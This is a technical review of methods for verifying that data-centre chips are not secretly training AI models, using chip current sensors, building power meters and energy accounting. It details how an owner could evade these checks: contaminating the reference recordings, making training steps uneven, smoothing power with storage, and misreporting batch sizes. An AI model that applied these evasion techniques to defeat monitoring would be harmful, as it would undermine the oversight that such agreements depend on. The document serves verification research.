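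Permitted and hidden work also had similar scores. Permitted windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and hidden training that ran beside inference scored from 0.66 to 0.71, against a threshold of 0.629. The lowest score in the run closest to permitted work was 0.658. Neither program paused during that run, so the chip's driver divided the time between them. When Kimpson allowed for the small number of recordings used to set the threshold, it could have been as high as 0.641, which is 0.017 below that run's lowest score.

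An alarm means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, and that work scored about the same as training. It also flagged every window of a training run in which the software discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. An agreement would have to require owners to declare everything they run, or the verifier would have no grounds for asking about an alarm.

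### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on a reference that the verifier records on a chip the owner controls. Kimpson altered the reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure. In one, the check raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In the other, it misses hidden training without raising any extra alarms.

The table shows the results. The last column covers a simple audit, in which the verifier has the chip run undisguised training and checks that the monitor flags it.

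| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Permitted work | Ordinary training as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | All flagged |
| Idling and prompt reading missing from both parts | Flagged, but an alarm was often already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Not needed, since the alarms reveal the fault |
| Both missing from the forest's examples, but idling used to set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Reveals the fault: 0.17% flagged |
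| Training in 18 of the 358 windows that set the threshold | Hardest side-by-side run missed completely | Fewer windows flagged than normal | Misses the fault: at least 99.66% flagged |
| Training in 50 of the forest's 730 windows | Full fine-tuning missed, LoRA still caught | No sign of a fault | Depends on the kind of training |

An incomplete reference is usually easy to notice. If inspectors forget to record a permitted job, the forest scores it as anomalous and the alarms continue for as long as it runs. The third row is an exception. The reference contained no idling, so the forest gave idle windows very high scores. Some of those windows were also used to set the threshold, which rose from 0.629 to 0.786, and everything else scored below it. Prompt reading was also missing from the reference, but it no longer caused alarms. Carelessness alone could cause this, so the verifier should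 at least check that the reference includes every job used to set the threshold.

The fourth row is more worrying because it takes only eighteen windows of training, or 90 seconds in a recording of about half an hour. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, so once training makes up 5% of the windows, the threshold falls among the training scores. Changing the percentage changes how much training is needed, but doesn't remove the weakness.

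Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, explain why this kind of fault stays quiet. They study outlier detection in general, with fraudulent payments as an example. Suppose the set that fixes the threshold contains n₀ normal examples and n₁ unnoticed outliers. The false-alarm rate is then at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F)

where α is the intended false-alarm rate and F is the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold. With 340 normal windows, 18 of training, an intended rate of 5% and F at 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.5%. The same outliers that hide training also make the monitor look more accurate.

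A verifier can't treat an unusually low false-alarm rate as a warning on its own, because an uncorrupted check can also produce one. Kimpson's uncorrupted check was meant to flag 5% of permitted windows, but on the test day it flagged only 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. The idle recording used to set the threshold happened to be less typical than the one made a day earlier.

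Bashari and colleagues suggest having someone examine the highest-scoring examples and remove only confirmed outliers, because removing all the high scorers automatically would also remove some normal examples and cause too many false alarms. In an inspection, the owner could repeat the high-scoring stretches of work while the inspectors watch. This might catch AI training in the threshold set, but not in the examples used to build the forest, because the forest would have learned to give it low scores.

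### Testing the monitor with known training

Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms doesn't show that a monitor works. The verifier can build the check without examples of training but needs them to test it, and the test result depends on which examples the verifier chooses.

Ordinary training differs so much from the permitted work that it stays above a threshold raised just enough to hide training running beside inference. A better test would mix known training into the declared job, as an evader would. The test should also cover more than one kind of training. With 50 windows of full fine-tuning among the forest's examples, the monitor still flagged all LoRA training, so a verifier who tested it only with LoRA would have found nothing wrong. Training that ran beside inference was harder to hide this way, and the monitor missed it completely only when training made up about 60% of the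 forest's examples.

Kimpson's other main advice is to witness the recording, so that the owner can't train during it. Inspectors who check nuclear warheads against a template have a similar problem, because they first have to establish that the template came from a real warhead. Kimpson's rebuilt hardened forest misclassified prompt reading as training, and a trained classifier could screen the recordings only if it avoided that error.

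These results also limit the rules that the check can enforce. If an agreement allows small fine-tuning jobs, an accurate reference has to include some fine-tuning, and the forest will then accept larger training runs that look the same. The check therefore suits chips reserved for inference better than chips used for many kinds of work. Comparing each hour's current with a recording of the specific job declared for that hour would probably help, because Kimpson's forest accepted anything that resembled any of the three permitted activities.

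### Real serving

Serving customers involves much more varied work than Kimpson's three activities. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to an inference platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The platform's customers used 9,174 models, more than half of which were private models that customers had deployed themselves. The number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400, and newer models displaced the early leaders within the year.

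A verifier might not need thousands of recordings. Some of the private models were fine-tuned versions of others, and models with the same layers and dimensions probably produce similar currents. A leading AI company also serves fewer models than an open platform does. Scher and Thiergart expect a few inference jobs to occupy most chips. That seems plausible for a leading AI company, but traffic on this platform spread across more models as the year went on.

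Changing demand may be a bigger problem than the number of models. Nixon and colleagues found that requests for most models arrived in bursts, and that busy and quiet periods tended to persist. The median answer also shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. A chip serving such traffic would spend a growing share of its time processing prompts, even if its owner never changed the model.

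Kimpson recorded prompt reading and token generation in separate runs, whereas a busy server often mixes them. The verifier could record many mixtures and levels of demand, which should reduce false alarms, but each addition broadens what the forest classifies as normal. The margin was already narrow with one small model, and nobody has measured how quickly it would disappear as recordings are added.

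Results are mixed on whether a job's current stays consistent from day to day. The full check flagged only 5 of 850 windows of token generation recorded on four different days, all at the very start of a run. In a rougher test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of a single run. Checking against them flagged 29% of token generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. A verifier would therefore need to record each job over several sessions.

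Software updates could quickly make those recordings obsolete. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that updates to popular serving software can come days apart. It also reports that a software fix made serving the Kimi K2.5 model on an AMD chip 7.7 times faster within 25 days. Owners can hardly be expected to skip an update like that to keep an old recording valid.

Kimpson didn't test software updates, but a large one would probably trigger alarms. The verifier would then have to inspect the new code and make new recordings, each of which would give the owner another chance to corrupt the reference. In the meantime, the alarms could hide the start of a training run. Owners might have to announce updates in advance and install them on a few chips first, so that the verifier could record the new pattern before the rest of the fleet was updated.

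The 85 minutes of recording take up less than 0.02% of a chip's year. Witnessing the recording is the larger burden, especially if every chip needs its own reference. Kimpson recorded and monitored the same H200, so the experiment didn't test whether a recording from one card works for another of the same model. Baker and colleagues' plan to record on the verifier's hardware depends on recordings carrying over in this way.

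The experiment is also very different from frontier training. The nearest equivalent for a whole building is a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which set its threshold using declared inference. Training a larger model might be easier to detect because its optimizer updates last longer, but its inference would look different too.

None of Kimpson's disguises were adapted to the detector, either. The recordings did not include diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best against earlier detectors, and nobody adjusted the side-by-side runs to lower their scores. In the run that came closest to permitted work, training was meant to take half of the chip's time, which would reduce throughput by roughly 50% unless the capacity would otherwise have gone unused. An owner tuning such mixtures against a copy of the check would need to reduce the score by only a little, less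 than 0.03, to get some windows under the threshold, but would need a larger reduction to hide a whole run.

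## The rhythm of training in a building's power draw

A meter on a building's power line is easier to install than a sensor on every chip, and the verifier can own it without going near the machines. It can't isolate one chip's optimizer update because it measures thousands of chips at once. But the chips in a large training run speed up and slow down together, and this shared rhythm, called the iteration cadence, is easier to detect when the run uses more chips.

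*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, October 2026) tests how well a verifier could detect training from this rhythm when the owner is trying to hide it. All its building-level results come from simulations.

### Why the chips swing together

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a real training job on racks of H100s. It reports that chips draw close to their maximum power while computing and can fall almost to idle while they exchange gradients, so the exchange shows up mainly as a dip in power. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at 80% for an H100 and estimates that the power draw of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

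The dips line up because the chips wait for each other at every exchange. Suppose 10,000 chips each swing by 200 watts. If they swing in step, their total power swings by 2 megawatts. If they swing at unrelated times, most of the swings cancel, and the total typically varies by √10,000 × 200 watts, or 20 kilowatts.

Inference has no such synchronization point. Even within one copy of a model, serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the steps keep changing length. If 29,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 were secretly training, their combined power swing would be 5.8 megawatts on the same assumption, while the other 71,000 would contribute only about 53 kilowatts of unrelated variation. Customers' requests do sometimes arrive all at once, but these surges don't repeat every second for weeks.

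The rhythm depends on the job. Choukse and colleagues report cycles lasting from under a second to tens of seconds, and most of the variation in their recording lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second).

### A simulated building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no recordings from a building that was training a large model, so they generated artificial ones. They started from a model that Ko and Zhu used in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) to study whether data centres could set off oscillations in the grid. Each training step has a high-power phase, which lasts for 55% to 80% of the step, and a low-power phase, in which power falls by about 30%. Steps repeat at a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and their length varies at random by about 10%. The 30% drop is cautious compared with the 80% that Jensen and colleagues report, although software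 that overlaps computing with communication makes the drop smaller.

The researchers also added a slow drift in the rhythm. In a real run, one overheated chip or congested link can slow every other chip for seconds to hours, and daily temperature changes alter the speed by another 1% to 2%.

Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so the researchers built one from published descriptions of serving software. In their model, power draw fluctuates irregularly between 0.1 and 4 Hz, which covers the whole range of training cadences, with short bursts when prompts arrive. They made these fluctuations large, as if the building ran a single copy of an AI model. In a large fleet, the fluctuations of many independent copies would partly cancel out, so training would probably be easier to detect there.

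In the simulated building, one main job uses 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the permitted version, inference replaces the main job. The detector therefore has to find one large run among several small ones, which have their own rhythms.

### Following a rhythm that wanders

A perfectly steady rhythm would produce a tall, narrow peak at one frequency, which standard tests find easily. If the rhythm drifts, the peak spreads across nearby frequencies. The researchers borrowed their solution from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where the target is also a faint tone whose pitch drifts.

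Their tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and gives each frequency a score:

L = ln(strength at this frequency) − ln(median strength in this frame)

It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of a path is

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

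A frequency 7.4 times as strong as the median scores 2 points, since ln 7.4 is about 2, and moving to a neighbouring frequency loses 1 point. A path therefore usually scores higher by following a strong rhythm as it drifts than by jumping between random bright spots. Even a recording of pure inference has a best path. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The researchers set that threshold so that 1% of permitted recordings would exceed it.

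When the owner wasn't hiding anything, the tracker detected every run at typical cadence drifts of up to 0.4 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

### The meter

Many ordinary power meters average their readings over a period, which can erase the rhythm. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies a swing of frequency f by

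|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

One-second averages keep none of a 1 Hz swing (sin(π)/π = 0). Each average covers exactly one cycle, so all the readings are identical. Half-second averages keep 64% of a 1 Hz swing and 30% of a 1.5 Hz swing.

In the simulation, the tracker detected 94% of runs with half-second averages but only 32% with one-second averages. It still detected some because one-second averaging doesn't erase slower rhythms. For example, a 0.5 Hz swing keeps 64% of its amplitude.

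The meter also has to take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, a 0.9 Hz rhythm appears as a false one at 0.1 Hz, outside the tracker's range, and detection fell to 33%. Two readings a second were enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out false rhythms, so rhythms above 1 Hz appeared at lower frequencies within the search range, where the tracker found them. A meter that does filter them out would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

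Grid companies already use instruments that exceed this. Phasor measurement units, which track the state of a grid, report 30 or 60 times a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) describes them as highly effective for slow oscillations but less accurate for fast ones. ESIG, an association of power-system engineers, wants high-resolution meters at each large facility and on the lines that feed it. Suitable meters may therefore be installed to meet the grid's own needs.

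The recordings are also small. At 20 readings a second and four bytes per reading, a building produces about 7 megabytes a day, while current sensors on 100,000 chips produce hundreds of terabytes.

### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

The simulated owner knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications, but can't tamper with the meter. The researchers tried eight strategies at various strengths, 46 combinations in total, with 200 five-minute recordings of each combination. The table shows the largest share of recordings that each strategy hid, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

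| Type | What the owner changes | Hidden from fixed-frequency tests | Hidden from the tracker | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Idle time between steps, at random | 88% | 24% | 159% |
| Timing | Cadence, through slow drift | 71% | 3% | 356% |
| Timing | Amount of work in each step | 88% | 55%, or 73% in a second form | None |
| Timing | Moments at which steps begin | A large share | None | Not measured |
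| Frequency | Cadence, towards the edges of the search range | A large share | None | Not measured |
| Waveform | Sharpness of the rises and falls | None | None | Not measured |
| Waveform | Power during the low phase | A large share | None | Measured only together with idle time |
| Mixing | Training's share of the building's power | A large share | None | Not measured |

The fixed-frequency tests are nearly useless against an owner who knows about them, since varying the work per step defeated them with no loss of speed. Adding idle time was a poor way to hide from the tracker, and using more idle time than the table shows hid only 12%.

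The result for mixing is weaker than it looks. When the researchers reduced the main run's share of the power, they gave the difference to the small training jobs, so the tracker may have detected those instead. The same could have happened when they raised power in the low phase, because flattening the main run's power draw would make the rhythms of the small jobs stand out.

An owner would more likely mix training with inference. A separate test comes closer to that case. Three classifiers, two of which used the tracker's score among other features, caught every simulated run that shared its building equally with unrelated work. An owner with a very large fleet could reduce training's share to well below half. The arithmetic of synchronized chips suggests that the rhythm would still stand out, but the paper does not test a small share hidden among realistic inference.

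### What irregular steps cost in learning

Varying the work per step keeps the chips busy, so the owner loses no speed. But each optimizer update then learns from a different amount of data, and that makes learning less efficient. The standard formula for the progress of one step is

h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

Here B is the amount of data in the step, and h is the step's progress as a fraction of what it would be with unlimited data. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, measures how noisy the gradients are. When B equals B_noise, a step makes half the maximum progress, and doubling the data raises that only to two-thirds.

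Dividing by B gives the progress per unit of data, 1/(B + B_noise), which shrinks as steps get larger. For a run with uneven steps, the progress per unit of data is the average of h(B) divided by the average of B. An ordinary run has steps of a constant size B₀, so the uneven run needs extra data amounting to

Δ = [h(B₀) / B₀] / [average h(B) / average B] − 1

Suppose B₀ and B_noise both equal 1, so that an ordinary step makes 0.5 units of progress. If half the steps have size 0.2 and half have size 1.8, the average size is still 1, but the steps make 0.17 and 0.64 units of progress, an average of 0.40. The owner then needs 24% more data, because the large steps gain less than the small ones lose. Raising the average step size also increases the data needed. Tripling the size of every step would double it, because progress per unit of data would halve.

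To measure how much extra compute the variation requires, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The form of variation that hid 73% of recordings kept the average step size the same. It needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings for it. The form that hid 55% made steps about three times as large on average and needed 267% more compute.

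The formula predicts 163% for the second of these figures, but only about 25% for the 93% figure. It therefore explains why uneven steps are wasteful, but an owner who found a better way of training with them might have much less overhead than was measured. The overhead also depends on how noisy the gradients are. In the formula, the overhead for the form with larger steps falls from 184% to 53% as B_noise rises from one to sixteen times the ordinary step size. Gradient noise in frontier models may differ greatly from that in a 30-million-weight model, and the researchers present the overhead at frontier scale as an open question.

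If the 93% did hold at the frontier, the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 56,000 chips instead of 29,000, or about $1.35 billion of extra hardware. An owner who had to stay below 10^26 FLOP would get a model that ordinary training could produce with 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Evidence over a day

A disguise that hides training in 73% of five-minute recordings still leaves it detectable in the other 27%, and a verifier can make 288 recordings a day. But in a building that does only permitted work, about three recordings a day will also exceed the detection threshold. The verifier therefore needs a way to combine weak evidence from many recordings without accusing honest owners.

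The researchers compare each recording's score with those of 5,000 simulated recordings of permitted work:

p = (1 + number of permitted recordings that score at least as high) / 5,001

A small p means that permitted work rarely scores so high. They convert it into a weight of evidence,

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the weights of successive recordings together. The alarm goes off when the product exceeds 1,000.

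If a recording scores higher than all 5,000 permitted ones, p is 1/5,001 and its weight e is about 35. Two such recordings give a product of about 1,250, which is enough for an alarm. A recording with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so an alarm would take five of those in a row. At p = 0.25 the weight is 1 and the product stays the same. Each less suspicious recording reduces the product by up to half.

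For permitted work, all values of p are about equally likely and the average weight is 1, so the product does not tend to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the product will ever pass 1,000 to one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The guarantee assumes that false alarms in different recordings are unrelated, but in a real building, one unusual permitted job could raise the scores for weeks.

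The researchers simulated 200 day-long runs for each of the two strongest disguises.

| Disguise | Caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven and larger steps (267% more compute) | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Uneven steps of the same average size (93% more compute) | 44% | 75% | 87% |

Watching for a month instead of a day would not catch most of the remaining 13%. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence didn't grow on average, so this test would never flag them. Whether a run escapes depends largely on its cadence, which the simulation picked at random. An owner who knows the detector might be able to choose a cadence that evades it, so the 87% detection rate could be much lower in practice. But each simulated run kept the same underlying cadence all day. A real run lasting months would change speed many times, and some of those changes might expose it.

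Detection of single recordings under the cheaper disguise improved slightly, from 28% to 36%, when the detector weighed all possible paths instead of only the best one.

### Smoothing installed for the grid

Owners of large data centres have a lawful reason to remove the rhythm. Power swings that match the natural frequencies of turbines and long transmission lines can damage equipment, and some grid companies now limit them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite Southern Company, an American utility, which caps a facility's swings at 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz. That range includes every frequency the tracker searches. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a 38,000-chip run would swing by about 21 megawatts, so its owner would have to smooth it. A run at the European threshold, with fewer than 4,000 chips, would not reach the cap.

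Choukse and colleagues compare three ways of smoothing the load.

| Method | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations | Software gives the chips useless work during the low phase | Up to 5% of training speed, wasted electricity and processor time on the host computer |
| A power floor in the chip | Nvidia's GB200 keeps drawing up to 90% of its rated power between bursts of work | 10.5% more energy in a simulation of the real job |
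| Storage in the rack | Capacitors or batteries charge in the low phase and discharge in the high phase | Extra equipment, but little lost speed or energy |

Cloud companies are developing their own versions. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that measures chip activity every few milliseconds and uses the measurements to smooth the load.

Storage is the most serious problem for the verifier, because it leaves the training untouched. If a chip's power swings by D watts and stays high for a fraction ρ of each cycle of T seconds, the store has to hold

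E = D × ρ × (1 − ρ) × T

Flattening a 1,000-watt swing with a one-second cycle and a high phase of 70% takes 210 joules of storage per chip. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that the power supplies in GB300 racks store 65 joules per chip. Even that cut the peak power demand of one training job by 30% and largely removed the variation in the rack's input power. The Vera Rubin racks, planned to ship in the second half of 2026, store 400 joules per chip, according to NVIDIA. If all of that energy is usable, they can flatten a one-second rhythm of this size before it leaves the rack.

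Slower rhythms take more storage to flatten. Jensen and colleagues point out that the largest dips in the recording that Choukse and colleagues published come about 22 seconds apart. By the same formula, flattening a cycle that long would take more than ten times the storage in a Vera Rubin rack. Batteries can provide it. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt battery prototype that spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds.

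Partial smoothing may do less harm to detection. The tracker compares each frequency with the others in the same frame, so shrinking all of them equally has no effect until the swings become hard to distinguish from the meter's own noise. In the simulation, that would take roughly a thirtyfold reduction. Smoothing that mainly removes the cadence harms detection more. Suppressing at least 90% of the swing near the middle of the search range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%, while suppressing half of it made almost no difference.

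The simulations did not include an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely. Metering the store, or the line between it and the chips, works well for batteries that serve a whole building or a row of racks, but if the store is capacitors inside the power supplies, the verifier would have to measure inside each rack. A fleet of 100,000 chips fills about 1,400 Vera Rubin racks, so a random sample would be manageable, but the verifier would lose the main advantage of metering from outside. The racks' controllers already monitor how full the capacitors are, and those readings should follow the training rhythm too, but the owner's software could forge them, as it could any other counter.

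Smoothing also weakens the argument that concealment is expensive. The owner of a Vera Rubin rack has already paid for the energy storage to satisfy the grid company, so the concealment adds no cost.

### Rhythms without training

A building's power draw can have a steady rhythm even when no AI training is happening inside. Three classifiers that had perfectly separated training from inference were tested on five simulated loads of this kind. Each classifier mislabelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

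One load was a decoy that ran complete training steps and discarded the updates. Its power draw would look the same as training's on any meter, because the chips do the same work. An owner who wants to hide training has little reason to run a decoy, so the other loads matter more: gradient calculations that don't update a model, a scientific program with a similar cycle, customer requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth.

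The last of these exists in real hardware. On a single A100, the researchers found that the card's power management produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Cards do this independently, so the effect should mostly cancel out in a large building. Honest inference could be harder to rule out as the source of a rhythm. A company that evaluates a model on millions of stored questions may run the same calculation on many chips in step, and so may servers that only process prompts.

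Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of the false tones their instruments produce, and a verifier could keep a similar list for each building. However, compiling the list requires access to the hardware, and an owner who knew the list could shift the rhythm of a hidden run to a listed frequency. If the rules permit small training runs, the verifier would also need to know how large a detected run is. The verifier can't tell that from the rhythm alone and would need other evidence, such as the total energy used.

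A rhythm in power draw can be hard to interpret. In July 2025, engineers at the utility Dominion Energy saw swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line just after another line went out of service, and at first they suspected an unstable grid. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the swings came from the normal cycle of a 100-megawatt data centre. In about a year of recordings, the rhythm was most often 0.2 Hz, but it was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz a year later. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

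The engineers did not establish what the chips were running. Their recordings show that a building's rhythm can be visible from the grid for days and that its frequency can drift. In December 2024, the frequency of the 0.2 Hz rhythm varied continuously, much as the simulated cadences do. The recordings also show that the power pattern of a data centre that isn't disguising its work may change several times a year, so a threshold set on one month's recordings could be wrong the next month.

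### Runs outside the search range

The most common rhythm at that data centre and the 22-second dips in the job that Choukse and colleagues recorded are both too slow for the tracker, which starts at 0.3 Hz. Multiples of a slow rhythm's frequency might still fall within its range, because a sharp-edged swing at 0.2 Hz also contains weaker swings at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. But a verifier would do better to search lower frequencies directly.

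Kimpson, Baker and Graham argue that an owner can't slow the cadence below the search range without wasting data, because the steps would have to be larger. That doesn't apply to frontier runs whose steps are already slow. Extending the search to slower cadences is easy in principle. At 22 seconds per cycle, keeping the same number of cycles per frame would take frames of nearly two minutes and recordings of about half an hour, which is practical when a run lasts for months. But cooling equipment and customer demand may also vary more on that timescale.

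Fast variation might provide a second clue. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that power can fluctuate at 5 to 30 Hz within the high phase of each training cycle. Detecting this would take a faster meter. Power supplies also blur changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds before they reach the grid, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

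A run at several sites can give itself away by making separate buildings swing together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* simulates three data centres on a model grid and measures how much of their variation is shared. For N sites with an average correlation of r between each pair, the index is

(1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

With three sites, it is one-third when they are unrelated, 0.8 when r is 0.7, and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The method takes one reading a second and looks for shared bursts lasting 10 to 30 seconds, so it would miss a cadence near 1 Hz. The same idea could work on the cadence itself with faster meters.

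All of this depends on chips waiting for each other. In asynchronous training they don't wait, so there is no shared rhythm to detect, and in low-communication training they rarely exchange data. The researchers tested only a mild case, a single run with an unusually unsteady rhythm, and their three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of it. Choukse and colleagues say that asynchronous methods reduce a model's accuracy or slow its learning, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. But they also ask developers to explore less synchronized training to help the power grid. If that work succeeds, ordinary training will become harder to detect even when nobody is hiding it.

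The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of recordings from real buildings. Ko and Zhu checked their model against public power traces and the experience of data-centre engineers, but couldn't test it on a whole facility because companies keep those measurements private. The inference model hasn't been compared with any real measurements. Experiments on a single chip can't replace those recordings, because a single chip has no other chips to wait for. On one busy A100 drawing 370 watts, the cadence changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

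Grid engineers have the same problem. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave as electrical loads and found that most of the combinations of model and behaviour studied involved no electrical measurement. Grid companies have recordings that show rhythms but not which jobs produced them, while data-centre owners have the job records. Testing the tracker properly would require both, from the same building over the same period.

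## Total energy as a limit on hidden computation

A verifier could also add up the total energy used, regardless of how the power load varies over time. Every operation takes energy, and training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, whose detector uses cumulative energy as one of its features, argues that training therefore needs three times as much energy for the same number of tokens. An owner can redistribute this energy but can't train without it. If total energy were enough to expose training, a verifier would need only an ordinary electricity meter, and an owner couldn't hide a run by varying its power draw.

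Hidden training uses energy, but the verifier sees only the total and has to subtract what the permitted work used. To calculate that, the verifier needs to know how many tokens the chips processed and how much energy each operation used. The token count comes from the owner, who can also change the energy used per operation.

### Energy per token

The threefold ratio holds only if the chip is equally efficient at training and inference, and the efficiency of inference varies widely with load. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one H100 running Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, used 4.70 joules per generated token when handling one request at a time, 0.32 with 16 and 0.10 with 64. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) reports a similar spread on an H100, from 3.37 joules at low load to 0.104 at full load.

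*Apertus* (2025) estimates that training an open model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 5 gigawatt-hours. That is 1.2 joules per token, or 2.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. At the same energy per FLOP, training a model with 8 billion weights would take about 0.13 joules per token. Generating a token with a model of that size can therefore take slightly less energy than training on a token, or 36 times as much.

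The number of simultaneous requests matters because they share the work of fetching the weights from memory. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, calculate the data a chip has to read for each generated token as

M / B + K × L

Here M is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the number of requests that share each fetch, K is the size of the cache entry for one token of text, and L is the average length of the text so far. They combine this with the time per token to predict energy. After they fitted the formula to a particular model and chip, its predictions for new conditions were within 3.73% of the measured averages.

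A verifier with reliable records of B, L and the timing could therefore estimate the energy of honest serving quite well. But those records come from the owner's software. Suppose an owner serves Qwen3-8B to 64 users at a time but reports only 16. The verifier expects 0.32 joules per token, while serving uses only 0.10. The remaining 0.22 joules are enough to train a similar model on one or two tokens for every token served. An owner who claimed to serve one user at a time could train on about 35 tokens per token served, although running chips that way would look suspicious.

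### Energy per operation

Counting operations instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could estimate the number of operations by multiplying a chip's power at each moment by the operations it performs per joule, then adding up the results. They warn that there is "no simple way to deduce" a chip's rate of computation, because that efficiency depends on the work. Utilization alone can range from below 1% to around 90%.

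Chips compute by switching transistors, which charges and discharges small capacitances in the circuits. The energy per operation is roughly

r = κ × α × C × V²

where κ depends on the number format, α on how many circuits the data causes to switch, and C on how far the data has to travel through memory. V is the supply voltage. Clock speed matters only through its effect on voltage.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much an owner could change these factors on an A100. The chip repeatedly multiplied pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations whatever numbers the matrices contain, so the researchers could calculate the energy per operation. They tested 60 combinations of format, data and memory use.

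| What the owner changes | Range tested | Most expensive compared with cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 times |
| Data values | Patterns in which every bit flips to all zeros | 1.88 times |
| Memory use | Data from main memory to data in the chip's cache | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | Not tested | About 1.5 times, estimated |

Wider number formats need more circuitry for each multiplication, which raises power use on Blackwell chips as well as the A100. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a Blackwell chip drew about 46 watts running a test program with 8-bit numbers and 16.75 watts with 4-bit ones.

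More surprisingly, power also depends on the data. A multiplier that receives only zeros hardly switches, while one whose inputs alternate between opposite bit patterns switches constantly. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that a large multiplication on an A100 drew 67% more power with random numbers than with fixed ones, and suggests bit flips as the cause. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also changed only the input data in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that their largest change in power was nearly 40%, with no consistent change in running time, so timing the work wouldn't reveal the difference.

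An owner has less freedom than this range implies, because a useful job can't run on only zeros. In a separate test that varied only the data values, processing ordinary random numbers took about as much energy as processing the worst-case pattern. To exploit the low end of the range, an owner would need a declared job with unusually regular data or many zeros.

Memory use mattered little in this experiment because the chip reused each number it fetched thousands of times. Token generation reuses each number far less. At two FLOP per weight for each token, the Qwen3-8B figures correspond to about 6 picojoules per operation with 64 requests and about 290 with one, including the chip's idle power. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory to matter much more for token generation, and their results for matrix multiplication may well understate the uncertainty when the declared work is running a chatbot.

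They couldn't test voltage because the computing centre didn't let them control the clock. Their estimate assumes that voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

### How much a meter can't exclude

Kimpson and colleagues turn these ranges into one number, β, the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the energy reading. They express it as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, hidden work could be as much as half of that maximum and still be consistent with the reading.

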